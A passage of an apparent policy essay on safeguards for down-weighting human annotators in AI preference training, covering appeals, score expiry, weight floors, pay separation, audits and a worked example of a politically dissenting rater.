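The reviewers need checking too. Buyl and colleagues warn that training on preferences could turn into a "kangaroo court" if developers leave annotators' discretion unexamined. A reviewer who can remove an annotator on a hunch has even more power over that person. Two reviewers could judge some of the same cases independently, so the developer can see how often they disagree.

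Someone who didn't make the first decision should hear any appeal. If the appeal succeeds, the developer should restore the person's old judgements in time for the next training run and pay for any lost work. It should then check everyone else the same rule flagged. Many people won't appeal, particularly if they speak another language or can't spare the unpaid time, and they shouldn't lose influence because of an error the developer has already found.

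### An end date and a minimum weight

Low scores can be self-fulfilling. Citron and Pasquale give the example of a borrower who pays more for a loan because of a score that rates them as risky, and is then more likely to default. An annotator with a low score may get fewer tasks and so have fewer chances to improve it.

A person's low weight should expire unless new evidence supports it. The developer could keep it for two months or 200 new items, whichever comes first, and then calculate a new score from recent work. Meanwhile, the developer would have to keep sending the person enough items to measure any improvement.

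A minimum weight, or floor, limits the damage from statistical mistakes. Suppose 10 of 100 contributors click at random and everyone makes the same number of judgements. At equal weights, the random clickers have 10% of the influence. A floor of 0.5 would leave them with about 5%, and a floor of 0.2 with about 2%. The developer accepts this noise so that no one loses all influence because of a score alone. The developer could still set a person's weight to zero after a reviewer confirms cheating, and would still exclude objectionable judgements as usual.

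### Keeping pay separate from weight

The developer should pay annotators for honest work regardless of how much weight it later gives their judgements. If pay depends on agreement, an annotator who expects to be in the minority has a reason to guess the popular answer. The developer then loses the opinion it paid for, and its reliability scores rise because annotators are hiding their disagreement.

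Separating pay from weight also makes a mistaken score less harmful, so the three-factor test requires less procedure. But it makes notice more important, because an annotator who still receives the full fee has no other way to tell that their weight has changed. After a review, the developer can still withhold future work from someone who repeatedly cheats.

### Auditing who loses influence and what changes

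Notice and appeals can't reveal every problem, because each person sees only their own case. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) argue in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* that audits should examine how developers handle disagreement at every stage, not just the finished system. Different teams or companies often control different stages, and each can correct only its own. If a staffing company screens out dissenters before the developer weights the remaining annotators, an audit of the weights alone would miss that exclusion.

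Relevant disagreement between annotators is worth preserving, but not every difference is. An audit therefore needs to separate people who were given less weight for failing neutral checks from people who were given less weight for disagreeing. It should also compare the two groups' hours, experience, language and mix of tasks.

In the second half of the audit, the developer trains one reward model with the weights in use and another with every weight set to 1, then checks how often they prefer different answers on the same pairs. Suppose they differ on 30 of 1,500 ordinary pairs (2%) and 60 of 500 political pairs (12%). Randomness in training can also make two equal-weight models differ slightly, so the developer should train a second equal-weight model to measure that effect. If the two equal-weight models differ on 2% of both kinds of pair, the weights have changed the political preferences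 far more than the ordinary ones, and a developer who claimed to be removing careless work would have to explain why.

Audits also need to look for people the filter wrongly flagged. Citron points out that if the software behind the American No Fly list misses a terrorist, officials may study the failure, but they probably won't if the software wrongly flags a four-year-old. Similarly, a developer will notice a troll who damages its chatbot, but it could remove thousands of sincere dissenters without seeing a drop in its benchmark scores.

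### Which safeguards are already in use

Some of these safeguards are publicly documented in AI training, and others only in related fields. Developers don't publish all their procedures, so some of the proposals in the last column may already be in use.

| Safeguard | Documented use | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Published grounds | Community Notes publishes its rules, code and data | Testing the code on invented dissenters |
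| Evidence of conduct | Attention checks and manual review in annotation projects | Weights based on repeated items |
| Notice and reasons | Partial explanations of American credit scores | A record and an explanation for each training weight |
| Human review | Manual checks of flagged annotators for the PrivacyAlign dataset | Having reviewers read the work before seeing the score |
| Appeal | Disputes over American credit records | Appeals against training weights |
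| Expiry | Time-limited suspensions for misusing complaints under EU law | Expiry of reliability scores |
| Minimum weight | None in the projects described above | A floor that lasts until a reviewer confirms cheating |
| Separate pay | Experiments that reweighted finished datasets | A promise to annotators that weights won't affect pay |
| Audit | Experiments comparing weighted and ordinary training on benchmarks | Comparisons by topic and by who lost influence |

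A lawsuit against the insurer Allstate led to something close to an outside audit. Customers sued over a credit scoring procedure that they said discriminated against about five million African-American and Hispanic customers. Citron and Pasquale report that, as part of the settlement, Allstate let the plaintiffs' experts criticise and refine its future scoring models. The plaintiffs got that access only after years of litigation, so a developer who wants outside criticism would do better to invite it.

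### Disclosure and manipulation

A developer may object that disclosure teaches people how to cheat. Citron and Pasquale think this is a weak argument for keeping credit scores secret, because faking a long history of paying bills is expensive. But they accept that gaming is a problem online, where people can create networks of links to raise a website's search ranking. Clicking thumbs-up is more like making links than paying bills, and one person may be able to open many accounts.

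Whether to disclose a check depends on how hard the signal is to fake. If a developer announces that it repeats some items to check for consistency, annotators who click at random won't know which items will come back, so they have to judge them properly or keep notes on everything. Announcing the check may improve the work. But if the developer reveals that reviewers look for frequent dashes as a sign of AI use, a cheat can easily delete them. This risk was part of the reason for the secrecy around AI use that contractors described to 404 Media.

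The developer can publish the grounds for reducing someone's weight, the types of evidence and the length of any penalty, while keeping unused test items and easily faked signals confidential. It would give the affected person the facts of their own case. If those facts would expose a test item, the developer can retire the item first. Someone who wants to see how the score works could use an old version of the software. Citron and Pasquale suggest this for credit scores because the current version keeps changing.

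Citron and Pasquale propose letting trusted neutral experts inspect whatever stays secret. An independent reviewer could check that the suspicious signals point to cheating and that honest people don't often trigger them. This is less satisfying for the annotator than seeing everything, but much better than trusting the company that made the accusation.

During a coordinated attack, the developer may have to discount accounts first and explain afterwards. It should set a deadline for the explanation, since otherwise it could discount any inconvenient group by calling its activity an attack.

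### Anonymous users, cost and sensitive data

Developers can send notices to users even when they don't know their names, which is often the case. To give a user a weight, a developer must already be able to link that user's clicks, usually through an account or device. It can show the notice and accept an appeal through the same account or device. Users who never return won't see the notice, so the developer should also publish how many people it discounted and why.

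Individual review would cost too much for a product with millions of users. At $5 each, reviewing 100,000 flagged users would cost $500,000. Reviewing a random sample of 400 would cost $2,000 and estimate the share of wrongly flagged users to within about 5 percentage points. If half of the sample were wrongly flagged, the developer should correct or drop the filter for everybody. People who stand to lose their income would still need individual review, but there are far fewer of them.

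Reviewers also can't always tell whether a single click was sincere. If a filter relies on evidence that no human could check, the developer should use it only to discount the clicks it flags, not the user's later feedback.

The hardest objection concerns privacy. Checking whether a filter removes more conservatives than liberals may require data on everyone's politics, which European law protects and which an unscrupulous developer could use to weight people by ideology. Much of the audit doesn't need this data. An auditor can compare political pairs with ordinary ones by sorting the questions by topic, and using invented raters exposes no one's personal information.

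For the rest, an outside organisation could run a voluntary survey and give the developer only totals. But if the developer discounted 30 of 1,000 annotators and 20% answered the survey, the auditor would have about six discounted people to study, too few to draw a conclusion or guarantee their anonymity. People who distrust the developer may also be less likely to answer. A small project may be unable to measure political bias directly, which is another reason to avoid weights based on disagreement.

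### A rater flagged for political disagreement

Suppose a rater has judged 50 political pairs and 100 factual ones. She disagreed with the majority on 20 of the political pairs (40%) and 3 of the factual ones (3%). Her overall disagreement rate is about 15%, just above the developer's threshold, so the software flags her.

1. The developer tells her what triggered the flag and invites her to comment. Her pay and weight stay the same during the review.
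2. It compares her with the other raters. If five people judge each political pair and every vote splits 3 to 2, the average rater is in the minority 40% of the time. She might therefore be completely typical.
3. It tests whether carelessness could explain the pattern. Random clicks on two-option items go against the majority about half the time, so her 3% disagreement on facts suggests that she clicked at random on at most about 6% of those items. The same habit would explain only 3 of the 40 percentage points on politics.
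4. She might have been careless only on political items. If she normally agreed with the majority, she would have to click at random on about 80% of them to reach 40% disagreement. The developer repeats 20 political items, on which someone clicking that often would match their own earlier answers about 10 times. She matches 17 times. Someone that careless would do as well only about 0.2% of the time.
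5. Consistency doesn't rule out deliberate false ratings, so a reviewer reads her written comments and checks her answers to political questions with verifiable answers, such as who won an election. The reviewer finds nothing suspicious.
6. The reviewer finds that two of the 20 disagreements favour answers that would deny a religious group the vote. Under the published content rule, the developer sets these two aside and tells her why. Her other 148 judgements keep their full weight.
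7. The developer changes the software so that political disagreement alone no longer triggers a flag, then checks everyone the old rule flagged.

If an annotator matches her earlier answers on only 11 of 20 repeated items, the developer has a reason to lower her weight on political questions. It should first check whether the time limit was too short or the instructions were confusing, and then test her again after a set period. Her factual judgements should keep their full weight in either case.

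The purpose of the task could also change the result. If the developer had hired her to apply its own policy on political answers and she didn't follow it, the developer could retrain her or move her to other work. It should then tell her why, and not record her as unreliable.
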